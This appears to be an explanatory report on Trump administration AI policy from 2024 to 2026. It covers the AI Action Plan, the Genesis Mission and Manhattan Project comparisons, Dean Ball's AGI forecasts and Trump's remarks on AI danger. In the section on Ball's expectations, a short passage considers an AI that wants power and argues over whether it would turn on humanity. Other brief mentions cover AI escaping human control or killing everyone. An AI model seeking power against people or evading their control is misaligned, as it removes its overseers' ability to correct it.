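The plan is easier to explain as an industrial strategy with fairly standard provisions for security risks. The Wilson Center likewise calls it "not an exercise in vague future modelling" and describes near-term goals that agencies could meet. Ball may still have chosen some of the language with later readers in mind. His account is reasonable evidence of what one drafter hoped for, although he gave it after Mythos had made that hope look prescient. It is much weaker evidence that Kratsios, Sacks or Rubio expected AGI.

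### What followed the plan and what broke with it

Trump carried out some of the plan the day it appeared by signing the orders on data-centre permits and AI exports. The Revolving Door Project calls Ball the primary architect of both. Since then, agencies have run model evaluations, offered grants and written new standards, according to the Wilson Center. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress four pages of legislative recommendations. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026) presents them as an attempt to make the plan permanent.

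Ball estimated in June 2026 that the government had carried out 30–40% of the plan, which he thought was good progress for eleven months. He praised the military's adoption of AI and expected the federal energy regulator to announce faster grid connections for large electricity users within days. He said some of the work is classified, so outsiders cannot fully check his estimate.

Ball was more critical of senior officials. He said the administration had imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice, and that they applied to everyone who was not a "US person". The plan had promised to export American AI, including models, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The only new trade restrictions it proposed in any detail were on chips and chipmaking equipment. One recommendation mentions controls on "the AI tech stack", which could include models,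 but the United States would agree those controls with allies. Ball said that people abroad, especially in Europe, had often told him they feared the Americans would turn off the models if angered, and that he had spent months assuring them this would not happen.

The June 2026 order on AI oversight is a more mixed case. When news of it leaked in May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described government review of models before release as a Biden-era idea Trump's officials had once mocked. The plan had already called for the government to test frontier models with their developers, but without specifying that this should happen before release, while the order's voluntary tests were to take place 30 days before it. Sacks said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), but in his essay of 26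 June, Ball called the result "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime".

Ball also objected that the intelligence agencies, mainly the National Security Agency, would run the tests, and that most details would be secret. The plan supports his first objection, since it gave CAISI the lead. It did not commit the government to publishing its findings on American models, so his complaint about secrecy rests on what he called the plan's "spirit". The plan also called for agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers. According to SmarterX, Ball wrote in the same essay that senior officials had fired a technical expert within days of bringing him in to run the centre.

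Ball thought that career civil servants and more junior political staff had read the plan and were carrying it out well. He said cabinet secretaries were reacting to Mythos without considering what the plan recommended. He saw them reinventing some of its ideas, such as building technical expertise inside the government and having third parties evaluate models. If he is right, the most senior members of his second audience became more worried about AI, as he had hoped, but did not go back and read the plan.

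## Comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing

Eight months before the AI Action Plan, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a national programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, in which the United States secretly built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Trump's officials soon adopted the comparison, but not the goal of building AGI. In November 2025 Trump launched a programme to speed up scientific research and likened it to the Manhattan Project.

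### The commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, is not part of any administration. On 19 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election, it sent Congress 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first was to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members approved the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, joined Trump's State Department in 2025 as under secretary for economic affairs.

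The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that only matched human abilities would meet the first description but not the second, which describes a superintelligence. Anyone running the project would need to know which of the two Congress was funding.

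The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating. Suppliers that cannot fill every order on time must fill DX-rated ones first, so a chipmaker might have to delay a phone company's order to supply the AGI project.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) the following February that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme "were all contracts with industry". Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. Vance gave Douthat much the same answer when asked about a pause.

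A freelance journalist complained in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* that the recommendation rested on "threadbare evidence". Kuiken's argument didn't need much evidence about China, because he thought Americans should assume that China's progress might surprise them "at any time" and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. The scientists who urged Franklin Roosevelt to build a bomb reasoned about Germany in a similar way. Their reasoning was prudent, but Allied investigators found in late 1944 that the German programme had made little progress, and the Americans continued with their own programme anyway.

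### Chris Wright and "Manhattan Project 2"

Chris Wright became Energy Secretary in February 2025. His department grew out of the Manhattan Project and still owns the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. On 24 February, outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos, he told reporters that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". He said it would be "equally harrowing if we end up second" (Laskey, *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*). He also called AI "a very powerful new tool", and Kratsios describes it in similar terms.

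Four days later, Wright and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman attended an event at Oak Ridge where scientists from nine national laboratories tried out AI models. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," Wright said, according to the local radio station WUOT (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* also quotes him saying that AI would "change our world in the next several years". That comes close to predicting transformative AI by about 2030, though he did not say what AI would be able to do by then.

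Energy Secretary Wright announced that day that his department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI, WUOT reported. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, he said the United States would win the AI race, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance".

The comparison then became a slogan. On 29 May the department posted on X that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that "THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". On 15 July Wright wrote that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project", in a post that The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* covered. That same week Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences to resume selling its H20 AI chips to China. The slogan was not much of a guide to trade policy, since the leaders of the Manhattan Project would not have sold key materials to an enemy.

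### Doug Burgum's "existential threat"

RealClearWorld's *Burgum Warns Whoever Wins AI Race ‘Controls the World’* (2025) describes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum as haunted by the fear that the free world will lose its dominance in AI.

At an AI summit in July 2025, he said the administration had identified "two existential threats, and neither one of them is climate change": Iran getting a nuclear weapon and "losing the A.I. arms race". *Trump’s Plan to Sabotage America’s AI Race*, by the advocacy group Climate Power, circulated the quotation and said he had "declared AI an existential threat". That summary is wrong, because the threat he named was losing the race, not AI itself.

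Burgum usually raised the subject while arguing about energy. The Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming* quotes him blaming regulation for driving out fossil-fuel power stations that run around the clock. At a gas industry event in Italy, he said that winning the AI arms race would "save the planet" (TechRadar's *What's going to save the planet is winning the AI arms race*). The claim that the winner "controls the world" implies that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, but in these remarks he didn't say how capable it would become or when.

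Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that June that the United States was in two AI races with China, one of them "for commercial dominance", which he described as a contest for an economic, military and geopolitical edge. Wright's and Burgum's remarks fit this commercial race well, and a country could lose it even if nobody reached AGI.

### How the Genesis Mission works

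On 24 November 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He made Wright responsible for the effort and gave Kratsios "general leadership". Wright put Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, in charge.

The order set no numerical goal, but the same day the Department of Energy announced in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) that the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Wright compared the mission to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

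The main product is a computer platform that connects the government's scientific data, the supercomputers at the department's 17 national laboratories, AI models and laboratory equipment. For example, a team might need a metal that can survive inside a fusion reactor. A model trained on decades of measurements would generate 10,000 candidate alloys, and supercomputer simulations would rule out all but 50. A robotic laboratory would make and test those, and the results would go back into the model to improve its next suggestions. Gil calls this a "closed-loop system". AI companies supply models and computing, and the order required Wright to settle who would own any inventions.

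Wright had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify the available computers, 120 to choose the first datasets and models, and 240 to review the robotic laboratories. By day 270 (21 August 2026), he was to "seek to demonstrate" a working platform on at least one challenge.

Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission provided no money for it, and the phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times in the order. In *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*, Beaumont (2025) reports that officials said the funds would come from the tax and spending law of July 2025. Officials presented the mission as the most ambitious use of federal scientific resources since Apollo. Beaumont points out that the same administration had cut billions of dollars from research, and that thousands of scientists had lost jobs or funding.

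### What it had delivered by late 2026

In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for work on 21 challenges and received more than 5,000 applications in six weeks. Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that no previous call by the department had attracted even half as many. The department announced the first winners, nearly 300 projects, on 22 July in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

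The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve larger awards that followed in October, worth $159 million in all. One team will build a detailed computer model of SPARC, a fusion machine, so engineers can test ways of running it. Others will design enzymes, find better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and develop a shared system for operating particle accelerators.

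To mark the mission's first anniversary, the Energy Department counted 297 projects at 369 institutions, 20 participating agencies and 33 challenges. It had brought Lux, its first supercomputer for the mission, into service at Oak Ridge in less than a year. Companies had promised contributions worth $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to models rather than cash. In June the department had agreed to a $1 billion partnership with Japan.

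These headline figures measure how much has gone into the mission, not what scientists have discovered with it. That is reasonable one year into a ten-year programme, but it means nobody can yet tell whether research is on course to double.

Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for work related to the Genesis Mission. "We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research.

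### The three programmes compared

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | People on the Moon and safely back | Twice as much from American science and engineering |
| Secrecy | Secret even from most of its workers | Public and televised | Mostly public, with some protected data |
| Ownership | Government owned the plants and the bombs | Government owned the spacecraft | Government owns the laboratories; companies own the leading AI models |
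| Total cost | About $2 billion | About $26 billion | About $7.5 billion in pledges so far |
| Cost as a share of one year's GDP | 0.9% (1945) | 2.5% (1969) | 0.02% (2026) |
| Finish line | A successful test, July 1945 | A landing, July 1969 | Doubling by about 2035, which is hard to measure |

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or 0.9% of the roughly $228 billion the American economy produced in a year at the time. Federal agencies have committed about $5 billion to the Genesis Mission and companies $2.5 billion, which together equal 0.023% of today's economy of roughly $32 trillion. That share is nearly 40 times smaller. Some of the agencies' money may be for research they would have funded anyway, which would make the share of new spending smaller still.

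The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of national output in its most expensive year, and the same share today would be around $128 billion. The government is spending far less than that on the Genesis Mission, but the technology industry is spending much more. Kratsios put the four largest AI companies' planned infrastructure spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, which is about 2.2% of national output. Several of these companies say openly that they want to build AGI or superintelligence.

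Kuiken was right that companies did much of the work on the bomb. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford. But the government was the only customer and owned what the companies produced. In AI, the government is one customer among millions, and it gets its frontier models from the companies that own them.

Success may also be harder to judge than it was for the Manhattan Project. Everyone at the Trinity test site in July 1945 could see that the bomb worked, but economists might argue for years about whether American science had doubled its output, since the number of papers could double while the number of useful discoveries stayed the same.

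### Was AGI ever the goal?

The commission named AGI as its goal, but Wright and Burgum did not in the remarks quoted here. Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in Trump's order, which set up the mission "to accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". At the launch, the department named three priorities: energy, basic science and national security, including the upkeep of nuclear weapons.

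The closest Trump came was to promise "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". Some of the work could help AI companies, since semiconductors are among the priority fields and an agent that learns to plan physics experiments might also help plan AI experiments. So the mission might bring AGI nearer even though that isn't its purpose.

In February 2026 Gil predicted that AI could speed up research a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). This is compatible with a doubling in ten years if AI speeds up only part of the work, although it sounds much more like a forecast of a rapid takeoff. Say a project takes 100 weeks, half of it analysis that AI can do 100 times faster and half growing crystals and waiting for equipment. With AI, the analysis takes half a week but the whole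 project still takes 50.5 weeks, so it is only about twice as fast.

The department said in October 2026 that its awards would "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence (SI) for science", but this was only Trump's new name for AI. His renaming order kept the existing legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department had apparently not finished changing its wording. One project on the list has "AI Advantage" in its title, but its description refers to training "SI models".

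### The case for the comparison, and the objections

The best argument for the comparison is that the Manhattan Project never entirely closed. Daniel Poneman's *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) traces how it became the Atomic Energy Commission and, after a reorganisation in the 1970s, part of the Department of Energy. The department's laboratories still have supercomputers, secret data, and physicists who know how to work with both. A president who wants scientists, companies and the military to cooperate on an urgent project can start with institutions that have done it before.

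Yet Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, also thought that the analogy between AI and atomic fission "breaks down rather quickly". In 1942 physicists knew that splitting uranium released energy and could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has improved a great deal since then, so researchers may be more optimistic now. The institute also objects that there is no agreed way to tell when AGI has arrived, which is still true.

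It also resembles the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which Ronald Reagan's government spent $1 billion in the 1980s. Officials then feared that Japan would dominate AI and hoped for machines that could reason on the battlefield. The institute says the programme failed even by its own standards. That is a useful warning about a government project to build AGI, but it applies less to the Genesis Mission, because a model that finds better battery materials would be worth having even if AGI never came.

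In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, questions the motives of people who make such comparisons. He argues that talk of China winning a race to superintelligence helps contractors and officials sell products and policies. Wright and Burgum did have policies to sell, mostly on gas and nuclear power, but data centres need a great deal of electricity whatever the two men's motives were. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at "approximately zero", a far more confident forecast than any Wright or Burgum made.

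A simpler objection to the phrase "comparable in urgency" is that the timelines differ. Wright told reporters at Los Alamos that the Manhattan Project had come together in two and a half years, whereas Gil calls his mission "a decade-long endeavor". Apollo is the better match because it was also public, took most of a decade, and depended on Congress for money each year. But President Kennedy got his money, and by the mid-1960s NASA was receiving more than 4% of the federal budget.

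### How "Oppenheimer has left the building" fits in

In August 2025, less than a month after Wright called the AI race the second Manhattan Project, Sacks wrote that "Oppenheimer has left the building". Sacks was arguing that AI was not a sudden and terrible invention like the bomb, while Wright wanted the country to work as hard and as quickly as it had in the 1940s. The two views are compatible, because people can want an all-out national effort on a technology without thinking that it might destroy the world, as they did with Apollo.

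Their jobs also gave them reasons to prefer different comparisons. Wright was asking for power stations and for work for his laboratories, which are best known for the Manhattan Project. Sacks was trying to prevent strict regulation of AI, which people are more likely to accept if they think AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

In practice, the Genesis Mission fits Sacks's views fairly well. He feared a union of state and corporate power, and a true Manhattan Project for AGI, with one secret programme under government control, would have come close to that. Trump instead set up a platform that about 70 outside organisations have joined, and left the companies to compete over frontier models. In the order, he also told Wright to consult the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, who was Sacks, about partnerships with those companies.

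Sacks's view is harder to reconcile with Burgum's. In December 2025 Sacks compared chatbots to "a better web search", and a country that came second in web search would not face an existential threat. He could reply that AI might matter as much as electricity did, so that a country that fell behind would lose wealth and military strength over many years. That would be a serious loss, but much less serious than having a rival who "controls the world".

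## Staff who expected transformative AI soon

Dean Ball is the best-documented case of an AI adviser in the administration who thought transformative AI was near. He worked alongside Sacks and Krishnan in 2025 but expected far more from AI than either of them did. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded on 24 September 2025, about six weeks after he left the White House, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%".

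Ball's job was broader than his title suggests. He told Statecraft that the science office had only 25 or 30 people when he left. The National Security Council had shared much of the work on technology, but after Marco Rubio reorganised it in late May 2025, "anything vaguely AI-related" went to Ball by default.

### What Ball expected, and when

Ball used "superintelligence" to mean AI "robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains". He thought it would arrive in five to ten years, "maybe a little bit longer", so roughly between 2030 and 2035. He expected AI to overtake the best people in particular fields in anywhere from one to ten years. He doubted that superintelligence would be almost godlike, able to design tiny machines by thought alone, because some problems require access to the physical world as well as intelligence.

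Ball's nearer-term forecasts were about dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he had expected "scary cyber capabilities" in late 2025 or early 2026, and similar abilities in biology soon after. He said this after Mythos had come out, so hindsight may have shaped his recollection. But the AI Action Plan had warned of such risks in July 2025, and Ball said early versions of Mythos had existed in January 2026, so the forecast for hacking was about right.

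His prediction about China was less accurate. In 2025 he predicted that DeepSeek would stop releasing its best model openly by the end of March 2026, because the Chinese government would have recognized the risk of catastrophe. That didn't happen, and he admitted the mistake. He also hadn't expected coding agents to become so popular.

Ball thought recursive self-improvement had begun in a modest way with GPT-4, since companies were already using each model to help build the next. He expected it to speed up, but gave several reasons why it might not run away:

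- Models would soon be able to write and run many experiments, but he thought it would take longer before one could pursue a big idea for weeks or months.
- People would still review much of the work, especially when it used a lot of computing power.
- Computing power would remain scarce for at least five years, and possibly ten.
- Each line of research would yield less as the easy discoveries ran out.

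A shortage of computing power alone could greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI lets a laboratory design ten times as many experiments but the laboratory has enough chips to run only twice as many, its research output roughly doubles. Ball described progress as a series of S-curves, in which each new method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Automation would move researchers through each curve faster, but they would still need a new idea to begin the next one. He was much less sure what would happen once AI could do a researcher's whole job.

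In June 2026 he still leaned towards gradual change, because he thought history usually has more continuity than people expect. But he called a sudden leap plausible and said that even a 10% chance would justify planning for it. He wanted AI companies to decide in advance what would count as a sign of a leap and how they would respond.

Ball thought it unlikely that AI would turn on humanity by itself. He argued that an AI that wanted power would probably do better by creating wealth, because the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses. This argument is rather optimistic, because businesses have to trade with people to get workers and customers, and an AI that could do all the work might need neither.

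Ball worried about what would happen to people in that case. He was confident that the economy would be much larger by 2040, but he could imagine a few people living off their property while most others were left with care work, religious work or sex work. He thought AI might do most of the mental work that people in cities like Washington do now, whereas Vance had told the Paris summit that it would "never replace human beings".

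### Why he opposed heavy regulation

Although Ball expected transformative AI soon, he objected to imposing strict rules quickly, mainly because early rules are hard to undo and might lock society into the wrong arrangement. He gave the example of a law restricting open models, which might prevent some misuse but also weaken what might be one of the best checks on a few companies if they became enormously powerful. He was willing to consider that open models were a bad idea, but he did not think anyone knew enough yet to settle the matter by law.

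As a technical example, he also said that AI in 2025 was poor at learning new skills on the job, such as operating an unfamiliar digger. Developers might solve this by giving a model a vast working memory, in which case he thought the rules would not need to change much. Or they might build a model that permanently changes itself as it learns, in which case a safety test done in January might give regulators little information about how the same model would behave in June. A law written before anyone knew which method would work could easily regulate the wrong one.

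His third worry was that interest groups would take over any new regulator. Teachers' unions, actors and therapists would want protection from AI, and an agency that Congress created to prevent pandemics might end up protecting jobs. Ball thought some of those protections might be worthwhile, but he wanted politicians to choose them deliberately.

He was willing to bet on his own forecasts in financial markets, but he also said that being 60% or 70% confident in them was not enough to impose policies on everyone else. Wiblin objected that waiting could mean missing the deadline, and that a government that started early could learn from its mistakes and amend the rules.

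Ball favoured acting early where the problem is well defined. For example, governments already know that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so they are right to replace it in advance. He put defences against hacking and biological weapons in much the same category. He also supported measures that would help in many different futures, such as making companies publish their safety practices and screening orders for synthetic DNA. But his policy of waiting to regulate the AI systems themselves depended partly on his forecast, because waiting is a good strategy only if change is gradual enough for lawmakers to see what they are dealing with.

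### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 Ball began attacking SB 1047, a California bill to reduce catastrophic risks from frontier models, in an article called "California's effort to strangle AI". The original version would have created a body to oversee the leading laboratories. Ball thought the bill's liability rules were premature, and he disliked its use of computing power to decide which models it covered. Later amendments softened his opposition, which was only moderate by the end. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

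Ball's estimate of how soon the risks would arrive changed the most. About a month after the final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned through a problem before answering. Ball used it and concluded that AI with superhuman mathematical ability, and probably superhuman coding ability, was "well within sight". He had also come to understand the bill's supporters better after months of argument.

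In 2025 he backed its successor, SB 53, a narrower bill that mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and protected whistleblowers. It still had a computing threshold, which he had tried to have removed. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, had proposed covering companies instead of models, for instance any company that had spent more than $1 billion on developing AGI. Companies already track their research spending because they can deduct it from their taxes.

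By June 2026 he counted an Illinois bill that would require outside audits of frontier AI companies among the "substantial wins". He had moved some way from his early 2024 position, although he still preferred private inspectors supervised by the government to a government agency that licensed models.

### What his colleagues believed

Ball has said less about what his colleagues expected. In June 2026 he recalled a "tough Overton window within the admin" on AI governance, meaning few ideas on the subject were acceptable. He also said he had written planning papers for the government about various scenarios, which he left out of the AI Action Plan. So at least one adviser inside the government was thinking seriously about such futures in 2025, though Ball did not say who read the papers.

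On his last day at the White House, Ball described the limits on staff in a conversation recorded in *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He said that the politics of AI on the right were in flux, in private as well as in public, and that staff had to keep to positions the West Wing had agreed. Some fairly prominent people on the right had called the plan's introduction utopian because it mentioned using AI to read ancient scrolls, which researchers had already done about 18 months earlier.

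The pace of the work also left little time for the subject. Ball told Statecraft that the White House chief of staff looked about ten days ahead, and that anything later seemed "impossibly far away". But he also thought Republicans were "quite primed" to care about keeping humans in control of AI, and said he had seen prominent ones do so, though he didn't name them.

By June 2026 Ball thought the argument over whether cyber and biological risks were real had ended, but he still thought officials understood the technology poorly. He said about 20 people were improvising the government's approach to AI, and 15 of them had little context for it. He was outside the administration by then, and these numbers were probably rough impressions.

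Other staff who shared Ball's forecasts are harder to find. The Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball* lists several other officials with ties to the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank Ball joined after leaving the White House. They include Alexei Bulazel, who runs cyber policy at the National Security Council, and Jon Askonas, who works on policy planning at the State Department. The profile describes their careers but not their views on AGI. Their links to the think tank are weak evidence of those views, since Kratsios once sat on its board and has avoided forecasting AGI.

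Working in AI testing also doesn't show when someone expects AGI. Staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, can measure how well a model hacks without forecasting when AGI will arrive. Similarly, Ryan Baasch took over Sacks's and Krishnan's work inside the White House, but Axios's account of his role, based partly on anonymous sources, gives some information about his policies and very little about what he expects from AI.

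### Two separate disagreements

Press accounts have often conflated views on AI's power with views on regulation. Fortune (2025) grouped Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios with Silicon Valley's "accelerationists", who want AI to advance quickly. That reasonably describes their policies, but it is little guide to what they expect. Ball helped write the plan the three were celebrating that day, yet his forecasts were nearly the opposite of Krishnan's.

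Platformer wrote that Trump officials had commonly believed that fears about AI's capabilities were "dramatically overstated". It cited Sacks's attack on the "doomer industrial complex" and Kratsios's complaints about international governance. Sacks did think AGI was overhyped, but these examples are about campaigners and regulation. Kratsios could object to international governance of AI regardless of when, or whether, he expected AGI.

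Ball told Wiblin he found the same confusion "deeply obnoxious". He thought a person could consider most proposed regulations foolish or premature and still expect "profound challenges" from AI.

| | How powerful AI will be, and how soon | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | General superintelligence in about five to ten years (September 2025) | Against a pause or licensing; for published safety plans and outside audits |
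| Sacks | AGI is "overhyped" (August 2025); Mythos is like a cyber weapon (June 2026) | Against a licensing agency and the proposed voluntary standards body; for fixing software flaws |
| Krishnan | Imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" (August 2025) | Fortune calls him an accelerationist; his own quoted remarks say little |
| Kratsios | No forecast; supports research on recursive self-improvement | Against rules for "hypothetical harms"; for technical standards and regulation by existing agencies |

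Sacks and Ball disagreed about how close AGI was, but both opposed a central regulator and feared concentrated power. Ball said that this fear was his original reason for defending open models, but that in public he had mostly argued they were good for innovation, because that was what people would listen to.

Krishnan's position on AGI is clear, but the evidence of his views on regulation is thinner, since it comes mainly from a journalist's description. Kratsios has explained at length how he wants to regulate AI, but his AGI forecast is unknown, and his silence doesn't show that he is sceptical. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he recruited Ball, whose concerns about advanced AI were already public. That suggests he could tolerate such concerns, but Ball's opposition to SB 1047 may have mattered more in the hiring.

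People outside the administration hold the other combinations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wants governments to stop its development. Ball thinks a global pause follows from Yudkowsky's assumptions, but he rejects them. Some critics on the left, whom Ball calls "un-AGI-pillable", want strict rules for AI companies but doubt that those companies can build anything so powerful.

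Officials' views on when transformative AI will arrive and on whether to regulate it still affect each other. Ball became more willing to support regulation when he concluded from o1-preview that the risks were closer. An official's opposition to a bill may therefore be a clue to their forecast, but asking them is much more reliable.

### The quarrel of July 2026

In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, which would try to look six to twelve months ahead. He said he wanted to be inside a lab because the most important decisions about self-improving AI might concern models that the public had never seen. He kept the right to publish without the company's approval. But because he now had a professional interest in OpenAI's success, his forecasts from September 2025 are better evidence of what he believed as an official than his later statements.

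The quarrel began the following month, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open model called Kimi K3. Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Ball thought the model competitive with the best American ones and warned that open development could make AI "ungovernable". Ball was surprised that China allowed the release, though he said he might accept that level of risk himself.

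Ball also said that the Trump administration would eventually decide that its "best strategy" was to create regulatory risk around using Chinese models. A bank, for example, might then avoid Kimi for fear of trouble with its regulators, even if no law banned the model. Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, since the policy would help Ball's new employer. Ball replied that he had been making a prediction and did not think the policy was a good idea, according to Axios.

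Emil Michael was much ruder, calling Ball the industry's "supreme village idiot" and claiming that Ball overestimated his own IQ by about 40 points. Ball had pointed out that several agencies, including the Pentagon, had already stopped their employees from using Chinese AI, which he thought had sent a message to regulated companies. Michael said these restrictions had come about through a "democratic process", not "some Deep State scheme".

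Much of the wider hostility to Ball was also about policy and motives. Paul Roetzer, the head of SmarterX, traced it to an essay Ball published on 26 June, which made 35 recommendations and criticised Trump's order on AI oversight. In the July exchange that Axios describes, Sacks and Michael fought with Ball over a forecast of what the Trump administration would do. Neither challenged his expectation of superintelligence or his view of how good Kimi K3 was.

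## Donald Trump on superintelligence and the dangers of AI, 2024–2026

Donald Trump has talked about AI in public for longer than most of his advisers, and more loosely than any of them. In February 2024 he said it might be the most dangerous thing in the world, and in September 2026 he called the fear that it would destroy humanity a hoax. He has consistently said that AI is immensely powerful, but none of his remarks below includes a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

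### A fake Trump and a false missile launch

In early February 2024, while still a candidate, Trump brought up AI during a discussion of digital currency with Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business. He called it "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" because there was "no real solution" to it. He had seen a video of a computer-generated Trump endorsing a product and found it very hard to tell from the real thing. He wanted something done quickly but said nobody knew what to do.

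On 13 June 2024 he discussed AI at greater length on *Impaulsive*, the podcast of the wrestler and internet celebrity Logan Paul. He called AI "a superpower" and agreed with his hosts that it was alarming. He imagined a fake video of an American president announcing that nuclear missiles were on their way to another country, which would have about 13 minutes to decide whether to believe it. Such a video alone would probably not start a war, because a country with early-warning satellites would also look for the missiles, but it could make a false alarm much more dangerous.

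In both interviews, Trump was mainly worried about people using AI to deceive. On the podcast, he also mentioned people who say that AI "takes over the human race". He responded, "Let's see how it all works out," neither agreeing with them nor mocking them.

Paul then asked what would happen when AI became "super". "Then they'll have super AI," Trump replied, adding, "Super-duper AI." He was joking, but he was talking about AI that did not exist yet, and this is the closest he came in these remarks to distinguishing superintelligence from the AI of the day.

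### "Foolish rules" and biological weapons

As president, Trump spoke more about opportunity. On 23 July 2025, at the launch of the AI Action Plan in Washington, he said that AI would "determine so much about the future of civilization itself". He compared the industry to a newborn baby that the country had to let thrive, and said that politicians must not stop it with "foolish rules". He did want some rules, but thought they should be "more brilliant than even the technology itself". That is an odd standard, since a simple rule can govern a complex technology well, as speed limits do for cars.

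In this speech Trump also complained about the word "artificial", saying that he did not like anything artificial and that the technology was "pure genius". He was objecting to how the word sounded and did not say that machines had overtaken people.

At the dinner for technology executives that September, a reporter asked Trump what concerns he had about China, Russia and North Korea using AI, including for military purposes. "Well, I have no concerns," Trump said, according to the American Presidency Project. He said that the smartest people in the world were sitting at the table, and that America's rivals "can copy, but they can't create like we can create". His answer was about who was ahead and did not address the danger. Rivals can make dangerous weapons by copying, as the Soviet Union did when it built its first atomic bomb largely to a stolen American design.

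On 23 September he gave a more cautious speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty from the 1970s that has no inspectors, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how the system would work, though it might, for instance, search trade records and satellite images for signs of a secret laboratory. Trump said that AI could be one of the great things ever but "also can be dangerous". Two months earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had warned that AI might help people develop biological weapons, while Trump presented it as a way to catch people who do.

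### "Bigger than the internet"

In 2026 Trump made larger claims about AI's importance. In February he told Tom Llamas of NBC News that AI would be the greatest producer of jobs, military strength and medical advances. He also predicted "tremendous good" and "probably some bad too", according to Axios' *From immigration to AI, 5 takeaways from Trump's NBC interview* (2026).

In June he told Marc Caputo of Axios that AI is "bigger than the internet." MEAWW's *Trump calls AI 'bigger than the internet', raises concerns about Anthropic* reports that he also expected advances in medicine, science and economic productivity. By late July he was calling AI "bigger than anything ever was", and in September he said it would be bigger than the industrial revolution.

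Taken literally, the September remark forecasts transformative AI. It is more ambitious than the comparison with steam engines that Vance made in Paris, but it has no date either. Trump also exaggerates a great deal. In the same June interview, Caputo asked him what the war with Iran had taught him about the limits of his power. "There are no limits," Trump said, and a moment later, "I know there are, but there are no limits," according to the transcript published by Axios (2026). His comparisons are therefore good evidence that he considers AI very important, but little evidence of what he expects it to be able to do.

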